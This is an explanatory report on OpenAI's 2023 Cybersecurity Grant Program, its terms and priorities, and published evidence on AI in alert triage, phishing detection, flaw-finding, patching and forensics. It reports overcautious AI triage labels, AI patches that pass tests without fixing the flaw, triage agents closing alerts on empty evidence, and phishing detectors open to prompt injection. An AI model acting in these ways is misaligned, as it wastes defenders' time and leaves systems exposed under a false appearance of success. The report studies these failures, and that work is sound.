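# The OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program: its June 2023 launch and stated priorities

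## The announcement of 1 June 2023: aims, money and how to apply

The OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program funds projects that use artificial intelligence to protect computer systems. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced it on 1 June 2023 with a fund of $1 million, according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Launches Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2023). Recipients could get the money as cash or as prepaid credits for OpenAI's programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send text to a model and get text back.

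The models in question are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and then answer or continue the text they are given. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship in mid-2023, could read a suspicious email, a server log or a page of source code as well as a news story, which is why such models are of interest for security. In security, a defender is anyone who works to protect systems, from a company's security team to a volunteer who maintains open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Defenders look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker can use, and remove them with patches, which are changes to the software. They also use monitoring tools that raise alerts, often in great numbers, and someone has to sort the real alerts from the false ones.

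### Spring 2023

Ten weeks before the launch, OpenAI had a security failure. By OpenAI's account, a server change early on 20 March 2023 triggered a bug in redis-py, open-source software that ChatGPT used to fetch stored user data. Requests from many users shared one pool of connections. When the server canceled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection and could go to another user. Some users saw the titles of strangers' chats. Strangers may also have seen the names, email addresses, payment addresses and last four card digits of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window, but not their full card numbers.

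On 11 April the company opened a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities in its systems. Rewards ranged from $200 to $20,000, and the firm Bugcrowd managed the reports (OpenAI, 2023). The maximum has since risen to $172,000, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The grants, by contrast, were for defending everyone's products, not just OpenAI's.

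OpenAI had already announced $1 million in grants for a different purpose on 25 May, when its nonprofit organization offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Five days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement, listed Altman among the leading signers in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signers in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

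Schwartz (2023), in *OpenAI Will Award $1M for Generative AI Cybersecurity Programs*, linked the launch to the March leak and a brief ban on ChatGPT in Italy. Adams (2023), in *OpenAI Launches Cybersecurity Grant Program As It Warns of “Risk Of Extinction”*, linked it to the extinction statement. OpenAI's launch post mentions none of the three, so the connection rests on timing. The leak may plausibly have made the company more concerned about security, but a fund for other people's defenses would have done nothing about the caching bug behind it.

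### Three aims

OpenAI gave the program three aims. The first was to "empower defenders", so that the newest AI capabilities would benefit them "first and most". The funding rules included no obvious way to ensure that defenders would benefit sooner and more than others. OpenAI offered grantees money and unspecified "other support", but did not promise them a model that attackers lacked. In November 2023, OpenAI said it had opened GPT-4 to all developers that July.

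Under the heading "measure capabilities", OpenAI sought methods for quantifying what AI models can do in cybersecurity, such as finding flaws in code or explaining malicious software. Schwartz took this to mean measuring how secure a model is, or how well it withstands attempts to make it misbehave or leak data. OpenAI's wording covers only capability. These capabilities are dual use, meaning that they serve both attack and defense, so a good test of whether a model can find vulnerabilities for a defender also measures, to some extent, what it could do for an attacker.

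The remaining aim, "elevate discourse", was the vaguest. OpenAI wanted rigorous and nuanced discussion of AI and cybersecurity but proposed no conference, publication or forum for it. It also set no target, date or test of success for any of the aims.

After the aims, the announcement listed sixteen project ideas, from sorting alerts to moving old code into safer programming languages, and then the rules for funding. In those rules, OpenAI expressed a "strong preference" for practical applications of AI in defense, which it described as tools, methods and processes. This favored the first aim over the other two. A way of measuring models could perhaps count as a method, but a project to improve discussion would have fit the preference less easily.

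OpenAI has since edited the launch page. Grantable's grants directory entry, *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, includes a note dated 5 February 2026 about the program's shift toward large-scale deployment of OpenAI's models. The original aims, sums and project ideas can still be checked in fundsforNGOs' *2023 OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2023), a listing dated 12 June 2023 that reproduces them.

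### The money

OpenAI planned to distribute the fund in increments of $10,000, as API credits, direct funding "and/or equivalents". It did not say how much would be cash and how much credits. At that increment, the $1 million fund could reach at most 100 recipients. The launch post set no maximum per project, so directories differ on the grant size. fundsforNGOs lists it as $10,000, while Grantable lists a range from $10,000 to the full $1 million. OpenAI's later offers were much larger, with $10 million in credits in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and a $1 billion commitment in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* that September.

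If an increment came as credits, the amount of work it bought depended on OpenAI's price per token. A token is a piece of a word, and 1,000 tokens make about 750 words, according to OpenAI's price page, *Language models*. Input tokens (what the customer sends) and output tokens (what the model writes) have separate prices. In June 2023, the standard version of GPT-4, which handled about 8,000 tokens at a time, had an input price of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens. The software developer Simon Willison indirectly confirms this in *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates*, where on 13 June he described a cheaper model's input price of $0.003 as a tenth of GPT-4's. The output price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens comes from OpenAI's November 2023 price table, which lists GPT-4 among the older models. The price was the same in April 2024, so it is unlikely to have been different in June 2023.

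If a security team sent GPT-4 each alert with the surrounding log entries, 3,000 tokens in all, and received a verdict with reasons in 500 tokens, the input would cost 3 × $0.03 = $0.09 and the output 0.5 × $0.06 = $0.03, for a total of $0.12 per alert. At that rate, $10,000 would have covered 83,333 alerts, or about 228 a day for a year, and the whole fund would have covered about 8.3 million.

The result depends heavily on the model:

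| Model and date of price | Cost per alert | Alerts per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | $0.12 | 83,333 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 16K, June 2023 | $0.011 | 909,090 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | $0.045 | 222,222 |

A team that received its credits in June and still had most of them in November could thus do well over twice as much work with them as in June, on a model that OpenAI described as more capable. In June, Candid.Technology reported that developers were still on a waiting list for GPT-4, so a grantee without access would have had to start with the weaker GPT-3.5.

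One increment was therefore enough for a serious trial of automated alert-sorting, but credits could not pay the staff to run it. Credits also probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, because its list prices likely exceeded its computing costs. If so, a million dollars mostly in credits would have cost OpenAI less than a million in cash, and it would have given recipients less flexibility.

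OpenAI took applications on a rolling basis with no closing date, and *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) was still inviting them a year later. The program excluded offensive security, which means attacking systems, even with permission in order to test them. Naraine's *OpenAI Unveils Million-Dollar Cybersecurity Grant Program* quoted the exclusion with its qualifier, "at this time", which allowed for a later change. OpenAI did not explain how it would separate offensive from defensive work, although one of its own project ideas, identifying security issues in source code, could also help attackers.

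The last rule was that applicants should intend to release their results "for maximal public benefit", and OpenAI would give priority to those with a clear plan for doing so. This did not oblige them to release their results, and OpenAI specified no license or deadline for release.

### The terms

Anyone who submitted a proposal accepted OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), sixteen clauses dated 1 June 2023. Most of them protect OpenAI, as a funder's standard conditions usually do. The company could accept or reject any proposal at its sole discretion and change the terms at any time. It could end a grant immediately over a serious breach, or if it judged that the project exposed anyone to liability or harm. Applicants promised that their proposals infringed nobody's rights and agreed to cover OpenAI's losses if that proved wrong. OpenAI's own liability for direct damages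 was capped at the amount of the grant or $50, whichever was greater.

Grantees could spend the money only on the approved project and were responsible for their own taxes. They could not sell or transfer credits or exchange them for cash. They had to disclose earlier research and ongoing projects related to the proposal, including any university program or outside funding behind it. This would have let OpenAI see whether someone else already supported the work, though the terms did not bar such overlap.

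Applicants had to be at least 18 but did not need a degree or an affiliation with an institution or company. OpenAI wanted to work with defenders "across the globe", though the terms excluded nationals of countries under a US embargo, people in those countries, and anyone on a US sanctions list.

Applicants kept all intellectual property in their proposals, but OpenAI told them not to include anything confidential, proprietary or sensitive because the program was for research intended for public release. OpenAI said that only authorized staff would read the proposals, but it did not promise to keep them secret. An applicant with a patentable method would have had to protect it first or leave it out. No equivalent ownership clause covered the software, data or findings that a funded project might produce.

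The terms allowed OpenAI to use a participant's name, project title, website and a short description in its promotional materials. Participants could use OpenAI's name only to mention their award, unless they had written permission for more.

The terms do not explain how OpenAI would choose grantees. They include no scoring criteria, reviewers' names, deadline for decisions or appeal process. OpenAI did not commit to publishing a list of awards or reporting how much of the fund it had spent, and grantees did not have to report results. The launch post suggested that practicality and sharing would count in an application's favor, but did not specify how much.

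OpenAI had been more specific a week earlier, when it announced its democratic-input grants. For those it published eight review factors, a deadline of 24 June and a notification date of 14 July. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants, issue a public report by 20 October and release its code under an open-source license. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) later reported that ten teams were funded out of nearly 1,000 applicants. Some of the difference follows from the cybersecurity program's design, since a program with rolling admission and many small grants cannot announce all its winners on one day. But such a program can still publish its criteria and keep a running list of awards.

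### The application form

The fullest record of the application form, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, is a copy from July 2026. It mentions "previous rounds", so the first applicants cannot have seen this version. It probably dates from after *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), in which OpenAI set new priorities and introduced credit-only microgrants, since applicants state on the form whether they want a full research grant or "just API credits". Two rules are word for word the same as in 2023: the exclusion of offensive projects and the sentence on public benefit.

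The main part of the application is a proposal of up to 3,000 words in plain text, without links or images. Applicants add a one-sentence description, up to 200 words on the problem they want to solve, and milestones by month and year. They explain who will do the work, what new datasets the work will create, which AI models they want to use and how they will share the results. In the budget, they must show what the team could accomplish at different levels of funding, which makes sense for a funder that pays in increments. Granted AI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program (OpenAI)*, a copy from May 2026, preserves some field labels missing from the July copy, including a request for the applicant's own relevant papers.

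OpenAI's guidance on the application form is franker than its launch post. OpenAI says it prefers a small project done well to a big one "spread thin", and it asks people who have seen AI models fail at security tasks to send the data. It warns that it cannot answer everyone, but applicants may resubmit a revised proposal in full. They must also acknowledge that OpenAI may already have, or may later develop or fund, projects "similar or identical" to theirs, and that it owes them no exclusivity.

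## The tasks OpenAI asked researchers to work on

OpenAI gave applicants sixteen "general project ideas" and did not rank them. They fall into five groups:

| Group | Project ideas |
|---|---|
| Detecting and responding to attacks | Collect and label defenders' data to train defensive AI agents; detect and counter social engineering; automate incident triage; assist network or device forensics; build honeypots and other traps; help reverse engineers write rules that detect malware; tailor threat intelligence to an organization |
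| Finding and fixing flaws | Identify security issues in source code; patch vulnerabilities automatically; improve patch management |
| Building safer software | Help developers make software secure by design and by default; help engineers build threat models; move code to memory-safe languages |
| Helping people and organizations | Help end users adopt good security habits; compare an organization's security controls with the rules it has to meet |
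| Protecting AI hardware | Develop or improve confidential computing on GPUs |

A honeypot is a decoy system without legitimate users, so anyone who logs in is probably an attacker. Reverse engineers take malicious software (malware) apart to learn how it works. A threat model sets out what attackers might want from a system and how they could get it. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent a large class of bugs in which a program reads or overwrites memory it shouldn't. Confidential computing uses hardware to hide data from the machine's operator during processing. GPUs are the chips that run most large AI models, so the idea of using it on GPUs concerned the security of AI services themselves.

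In 2024, Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, invited applications on OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?*, a podcast about open-source security. He gave memory-safe languages and confidential computing for GPUs as examples of work he would like to fund.

### What GPT-4 could do in 2023

Before the launch, OpenAI had assessed the security skills of GPT-4, its best model. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published that March, the company reported that GPT-4 could draft phishing emails and speed up tasks such as reading audit logs or summarizing data from an attack. Hallucinations (plausible but false statements) and a small context window (the amount of text it could take in at once) limited its usefulness. Outside experts hired by OpenAI found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to fit in the context window, but was bad at writing code to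 exploit them. Existing tools were better for harder work, such as finding new vulnerabilities.

In one published example, GPT-4 listed five weaknesses in a short program, including an outdated method of protecting passwords and a secret key written into the code. OpenAI acknowledged that it had cherry-picked its examples.

These findings are dated, since the model finished training in August 2022, but they suggest which project ideas were within reach at the launch. Triage and forensics involve a lot of log reading, which GPT-4 could already do with some success, whereas finding and patching flaws depended more on improvements in later models. The experts had tested GPT-4's ability to help with social engineering attacks but not its ability to recognize them.

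In June 2024, Knight still thought language models had "historically underperformed" at finding and fixing vulnerabilities in source code. Grantees at Boston University were studying this weakness.

### Incident triage

In incident triage, an analyst judges whether each alert is real and how urgent it is, then closes it or passes it on for deeper investigation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes triage at the security center of a large university, where two of the researchers worked as analysts for fourteen months. If an alert involves a suspicious outside address, the analyst looks it up in threat-intelligence services and searches the logs for the campus computer that contacted it. The analyst then matches that computer's temporary network address to a device, and the device to its owner. Deciding whether the alert is real takes a small fraction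 of the time. A language model that can run these searches could gather the evidence and draft the report.

A false alarm wastes an analyst's time, and many of them make the whole team less attentive. Closing an alert about a real attack is usually worse, because the team may never look at it again.

Real attacks are so rare among alerts that even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 alerts are real, and that a detector catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

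- Real alerts flagged: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- Harmless alerts flagged: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100
- Share of flagged alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8%

The detector is still useful because analysts have 109 alerts to check instead of 10,000, though they miss one real attack. Catching all ten attacks would only raise the share of flagged alerts that are real to 9% (10 of 110). For half of the flagged alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

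Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured how well GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, triages security alerts. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack, and gave the model 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. For each alert, the model had to decide which logs to search. The researchers tried five common workflows, from a few quick searches to elaborate self-checking, and every one missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest and cheapest workflow missed the fewest. In about a third of the misses, the model's searches had returned nothing and it closed the alert anyway. Self-review made the results worse, and in one set-up it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

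The researchers then divided the work among several agents running on the same model. An investigator gathers evidence and gives a verdict, a challenger that cannot see the investigator's reasoning looks for flaws in the verdict, and a judge makes the final decision. The judge may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the search was thorough enough. This design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts.

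The published rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%, close to the rate in the example above. About 95% of its flagged alerts were real, but only because 18% of the alerts in the test were real. With 10 real alerts in 10,000, the same error rates would produce about 127 flagged alerts, about 10 of them real. The test also used a single scenario, and nearly all of its attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning.

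Small tests can overstate performance even more. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 scored 97.1% on a set of 35 alerts but missed one of the five real attacks.

Banstola and colleagues also tried AI triage in live work. They built an assistant on a locally run model so that no sensitive data left the university, and six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. The heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time per ticket, judging by their own estimates of how long the work took by hand. Analysts kept at least some of the assistant's text in 91% of their reports, but kept its verdict in only 67%.

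Part of the gap came from excessive caution. The assistant labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from a single rule triggered by a type of network tunnel. Analysts knew that students routinely set up such tunnels, but the assistant had no tool for finding this out.

### Social engineering

Social engineering is tricking people into giving access, money or information, for example with a fake email. When an employee reports a suspicious email, an analyst checks whether the sender's address is forged, examines the links and attachments in an isolated environment, and considers whether the request makes sense. A language model can help with the last step by reading the message for signs of a pretext. Microsoft's phishing agent reads messages this way, and also test-runs links and files and analyzes screenshots.

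A missed phishing email can lead to a stolen password or a fraudulent payment, and a false alarm can hide a genuine invoice. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) reports that language models used alone tend to flag too much legitimate mail, and proposes showing the model some of the recipient's past legitimate emails. When phishing is rare, even an accurate model can produce a large share of false alarms. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 classified 97.2% of English emails correctly, but only 66.7% of the English emails it flagged were phishing, compared with 14.8% of the Bangla emails it flagged.

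The models in that study were also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads so that the model will follow them. This is a problem for a phishing detector because it has to read text written by attackers.

Microsoft has tested its agent in a randomized trial. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) divided 167 professional analysts into three groups and had each analyst judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. The control group worked without AI. The second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it judged malicious at the top of the queue. The third group saw the emails in the same order, with no mention of AI.

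Analysts who saw the verdicts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. The factor fell to 3.1 when Bono assumed a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails. About 83% of the gain came from skipping emails the agent had cleared. The analysts did read those emails in the trial, and Bono later calculated how much time skipping them would have saved.

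The benefit therefore depends on how rarely the agent clears a malicious email. It made no mistakes on the 93 emails, but only 11 were malicious, so Bono planted some wrong verdicts. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, against 17% in the control group. Bono concludes that analysts gain little from looking at cleared emails. This result seems at least as good a reason to have someone check a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict.

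The measured gains are smaller for the recipients of scams. In an experiment reported in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), AI assistance made people about 6% more accurate at telling scam messages from harmless ones. People already scored between 94% and 99% without help on three of the four types of scam.

### Finding flaws in source code

To find flaws, a reviewer starts with a program's source code or a proposed change to it, traces how outside data moves through the program, and looks for a point where unexpected data could do damage. The reviewer then builds an input that triggers the fault as proof. Static analyzers help by scanning the code without running it, while fuzzers run the program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. A language model can help infer, to some extent, what the code is meant to do. Maintainers, who may be volunteers, have to spend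 time disproving false reports, and missed flaws reach every user.

The largest public test has been the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it with the health research agency ARPA-H. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits, equal to over a third of OpenAI's grant fund. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source projects in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. Together they found 54 of these and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

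The systems also found flaws nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and *SoK*, a later study of the contest (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), counted 25. DARPA then paid the finalists to search important software outside the contest. They had found 83 more vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Language models account for only part of these results. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same planted flaws under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63 without any AI. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Six of the seven AI systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. The models were most useful where random changes to an input rarely trigger a flaw, for example when a program accepts only a complicated file format or checks its input against a mathematical condition.

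Engineering also affected the ranking. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, largely because its system kept running while others failed. One likely cause of the failures was the network analyzer Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code and needed about a terabyte of disk space.

The systems were less impressive at judging other tools' reports. The organizers sent out 13 warnings in the format of a static analyzer, 5 of them false. Of the teams that relied on a language model's judgment, one judged 10 correctly and another judged 9.

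### Writing and managing patches

To write a patch, a programmer starts from a confirmed flaw, finds its root cause, changes the code and rebuilds the program. The programmer then checks that the input that triggered the flaw no longer does, and runs the project's tests to make sure everything else still works. A language model can repeat this cycle until the tests pass. In DARPA's final, teams submitted their patches in an average of 45 minutes.

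A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and to a minimal patch-writing agent taken from Team Atlanta's system. Experts read the patches that passed every automatic check and judged 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the minimal agent's to be wrong. For the two top-ranked contest systems, the figures were 16% and 21%. Some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing its cause. Another stopped a crash in image-processing software but produced the wrong colors along the edges of pictures.

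A patch like this can be worse than none, because the maintainer may accept it and believe the flaw is fixed. Both agents date from 2025, so newer agents probably make fewer of these mistakes.

Patch management is deciding which patches to install, where and when. An administrator checks which of the organization's machines need the available patches, estimates which flaws attackers are likely to use, tests the patches and schedules them for times when an interruption does little harm. A language model could match software makers' notices to the list of machines and propose an order for installing the patches. If it misjudges how serious a flaw is, the organization may interrupt a working system for little benefit or leave a system open to attack although a fix exists.

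There is no good evidence on this task. Competitors in the AI Cyber Challenge only had to submit patches, not install them on a working hospital or bank network.

### Forensics

Forensics is reconstructing what happened on a device or network from the traces left behind. The investigator may have disks, logs and memory dumps, which are copies of everything a computer held in its working memory at one moment. The investigator preserves this material, extracts the relevant records, puts events in order and checks each suspicion against independent facts. For example, an investigator who finds a strange program compares its digital fingerprint with those of known malware and checks which program started it.

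A language model could follow such leads through far more records than a person has time to read. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tests this ability on reconstructed attacks. An AI agent starts with a prescribed set of searches and then chooses its own, moving from a computer to a process, a file or a network address. In one case, the agent correctly dismissed a routine certificate check that happened close to the attack, and wrote a report that cited its evidence.

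Mistakes in forensics can have consequences long after the incident. Investigators who follow a false lead may blame an innocent person or bring a case that fails in court. If they miss a trace of the attack, the attacker may still be able to get back in.

The evidence for AI here is much weaker than for triage or phishing. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) reports that 40 of 42 items of evidence were extracted correctly, but in a single case study. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists a 2024 study in which AI cut the time for forensic reports by 58%, also in case studies.

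*AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* (2026) tested an AI tool on 20 memory dumps, half of them infected, with a one-line request to analyze them. The tool produced a superficial 15-page report that flagged several harmless processes as malicious. Asked to identify an attacker from an email's technical header, it drew conclusions from forged data, whereas a human analyst recognized the forgery and reported that the header was not enough to identify the attacker. A one-line request is a poor test of what a well-designed system could do, but a hurried investigator might well use one.

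## The case for favoring defenders, and the first reactions

In the launch post, OpenAI gave a short argument for optimism about defense. It began with an old saying in security that defense "must be correct 100% of the time", while attackers have to be right only once. It granted that attackers "face fewer constraints", but said defenders have something more valuable, "coordination towards a common goal of keeping people safe". AI is not part of this argument and appears only in the program's goal of changing the balance of power through both AI and coordination.

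### The arithmetic of the saying

Suppose a company has 100 entry points, such as servers, laptops and employee accounts, and each has a 99% chance of withstanding an attack. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so an attacker gets in somewhere about 63% of the time. To raise the chance that all of them hold to 90%, the company would have to make each entry point about ten times less likely to fail.

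The saying covers only the break-in, though. An intruder who wants the customer database may still have to explore the network, steal a password, move to another machine, reach the data and copy it out. If each of these five steps carries a 50% chance of detection, the chance of completing them all unseen is 0.5^5, or about 3%. The defender needs only one detection at this stage, so the intruder is the one who has to be right every time. The chance of both breaking in and finishing unseen is about 2%.

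These odds depend heavily on whether the defenses fail independently. If one monitoring tool watches all five steps, they share its blind spots, and if an intruder who evades it once can evade it every time, the chance of finishing unseen rises from 3% to 50%. Shared software has a mixed effect at the 100 entry points. If they all hold or fail together, the chance that all of them hold is 99%, but a single flaw opens every one.

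The 3% also applies to only one attempt. After 22 independent attempts, an intruder has about an even chance of succeeding undetected at least once. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes that layered defenses traditionally worked because attackers lacked the resources to get through every layer at every target. AI agents could greatly reduce the resources needed.

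Coordination is a reasonable response to attackers who can keep trying. A company that catches an attempt can share the attacker's internet address and the malware's fingerprints so that the next target can block both, and one patch protects everyone who installs it. But attackers coordinate too. Ransomware gangs rent their software to partners and buy stolen passwords from specialists. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, describes how a skilled attacker could direct a swarm of AI agents at targets around the world. Defenders are often competitors with reasons to keep a breach quiet. Their main advantage is probably that they can coordinate openly and with the law's support, a point OpenAI did not mention.

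*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, still repeats the saying, applying it to AI agents: an attacking agent needs only one overlooked case, while the defense has to secure every path through the system.

### The balance between offense and defense

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) follows the usual approach in defining the offense-defense balance, a term from military studies, as the investment each side needs to win relative to the other. Other definitions use the damage an attack does or the difficulty of carrying it out. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, argues that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful, and that the strategic question is how AI shifts the balance. On that view, OpenAI did not need to refute the saying, because defenders can gain from AI even if they are at a disadvantage.

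Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the idea to cybersecurity in 2019. In their model of software flaws, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. For example, if a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share p of them, attackers can use the flaws they have found that defenders have not fixed. If defenders fix everything they find, 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws are open to attack on average, a number that rises until p reaches one half and then falls. If they fix only half of what they find, the number is 100 × p × (1 − p/2), which keeps rising until both sides find every flaw.

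| Share of flaws each side finds | Open to attack if defenders fix all they find | Open to attack if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

As search improves, it eventually favors defenders in the middle column, but never in the last one. The calculation also leaves out timing. Two sides using the same AI model would tend to find the same flaws, so the advantage would go to whichever side looked first. This is the best reason for giving defenders a new model early.

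*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses a more realistic model, in which flaws attract attackers while they wait in a queue for repair. It treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks, so faster patching is not enough if discovery falls behind the growth in attacks. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the number of open flaws grows sharply if only the attackers use AI. Both papers use illustrative rates, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

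Some experimental evidence comes from 23 contests between attacking and defending AI agents, cited in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026). The defenders patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, and the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant when a successful defense had to keep the system running and prevent every intrusion, which is roughly the standard in the saying. The two percentages measure different things, and 23 contests are too few to show that the sides were equal.

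The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and says the outcome depends partly on choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards. This supports the idea of a grant program, since funding is one of those choices. But the report also notes that operators of critical systems find it hard to adopt AI tools without standard ways of checking their quality, while attackers face no such constraint. Small grants are unlikely to remove this disadvantage.

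### Why excluding offensive projects did not settle dual use

Excluding offensive projects kept OpenAI's money away from obvious attack tools, but it could not separate defensive from offensive knowledge, because much of the work is the same. OpenAI gave an example in February 2026, when it announced a scheme to give vetted users freer access to its models for security work. A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a developer who means to patch them or from someone planning a break-in. OpenAI added that restrictions meant to prevent harm had caused friction for people working in good faith.

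A grant reviewer has more information than a model does, including the applicant's name, plan and budget. But neither can control what happens after publication. If a grantee releases a flaw-finding tool to the public, as the program encouraged, attackers can use it too.

An applicant's stated purpose is not much help either. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), researchers who build AI agents to break into systems mostly say they do it to prepare defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that defenders need such agents, because tools that only look for flaws are poor at predicting how an attack will unfold. OpenAI's 2023 rules would probably have excluded a project built on that argument, though a source-code scanner with many of the same abilities would have qualified.

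Some of OpenAI's project ideas were less likely to help attackers than others. Moving a program to a memory-safe language removes flaws without producing a list of them, and a honeypot is of little use to an attacker. Automatic patching can help both sides, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and every machine without the patch remains vulnerable. OpenAI could have favored the projects that help defenders most and attackers least.

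### Reactions in June 2023

Most outlets restated the launch post. Naraine did so accurately in the trade publication SecurityWeek and quoted no outside expert. SC Media's *New $1M cybersecurity grant unveiled by OpenAI* relayed that article, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is launching a $1M Cybersecurity Grant Program* condensed the post to a paragraph.

Adams, at the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto, made the clearest criticism, calling the fund "arguably meager" for a company projecting $1 billion in revenue by 2024. Adams expected some people to see it as "a token gesture". The fund was 0.1% of the projected revenue, so the criticism of OpenAI's generosity is fair, but it is less relevant to whether $10,000 was enough for a useful small project.

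McKay took the opposite view in *OpenAI Launches $1 Million Cybersecurity Grant Program*, calling such initiatives "not just commendable" but critical. McKay expected the money to contribute significantly to safer AI, but the article gives no evidence for this. The news site DailyAI called OpenAI's willingness to invite public collaboration "admirable", but in a passage mainly about the democratic-input grants.

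Several articles got details wrong. CoinGeek reported that successful projects would receive "up to $10,000", but $10,000 was the increment for grants, not the maximum. The grant directory GrantExec still lists it as the top award. CoinGeek also wrote that projects on social engineering and source code were more likely to win funding, although OpenAI had expressed no such preference. It presented the saying about defense as OpenAI's own reason for favoring defensive work, but OpenAI had quoted the saying in order to answer it.

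Schwartz's *OpenAI Will Award $1M for Generative AI Cybersecurity Programs* presented the program's three aims as three categories of submission, including one for management practices and security strategies. Applicants who relied on that article could have written a proposal for a category that did not exist. WinBuzzer described the fund as "$10,000 API credits and direct funds", leaving unclear whether the $10,000 increment also applied to the cash.

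None of these articles quotes a security practitioner. Searches of Reddit, Hacker News, the forum LessWrong and security newsletters found no comments from named practitioners, though some discussion may have disappeared or never been public. The surviving articles either repeat OpenAI's claim about coordination or omit it, and none tests it.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

By 2026 there was evidence on what happens when defenders get a powerful model first. CSIS argued that year that AI "will not automatically bolster defenders". It warned of a transition period in which attackers could move faster than defenders' existing processes, and noted that the strongest results for AI in defense still came from pilots and controlled settings. It expected open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities to lag because they often lack money, urgency and expertise. The report makes policy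 proposals for the United States and contains no measurements of these effects, but CSIS's expectation about open-source projects can be checked.

In April 2026 OpenAI's competitor Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model for finding software flaws. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself and published a ledger of the results. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported how the findings stood on 2 November:

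| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Valid but not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers, no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |

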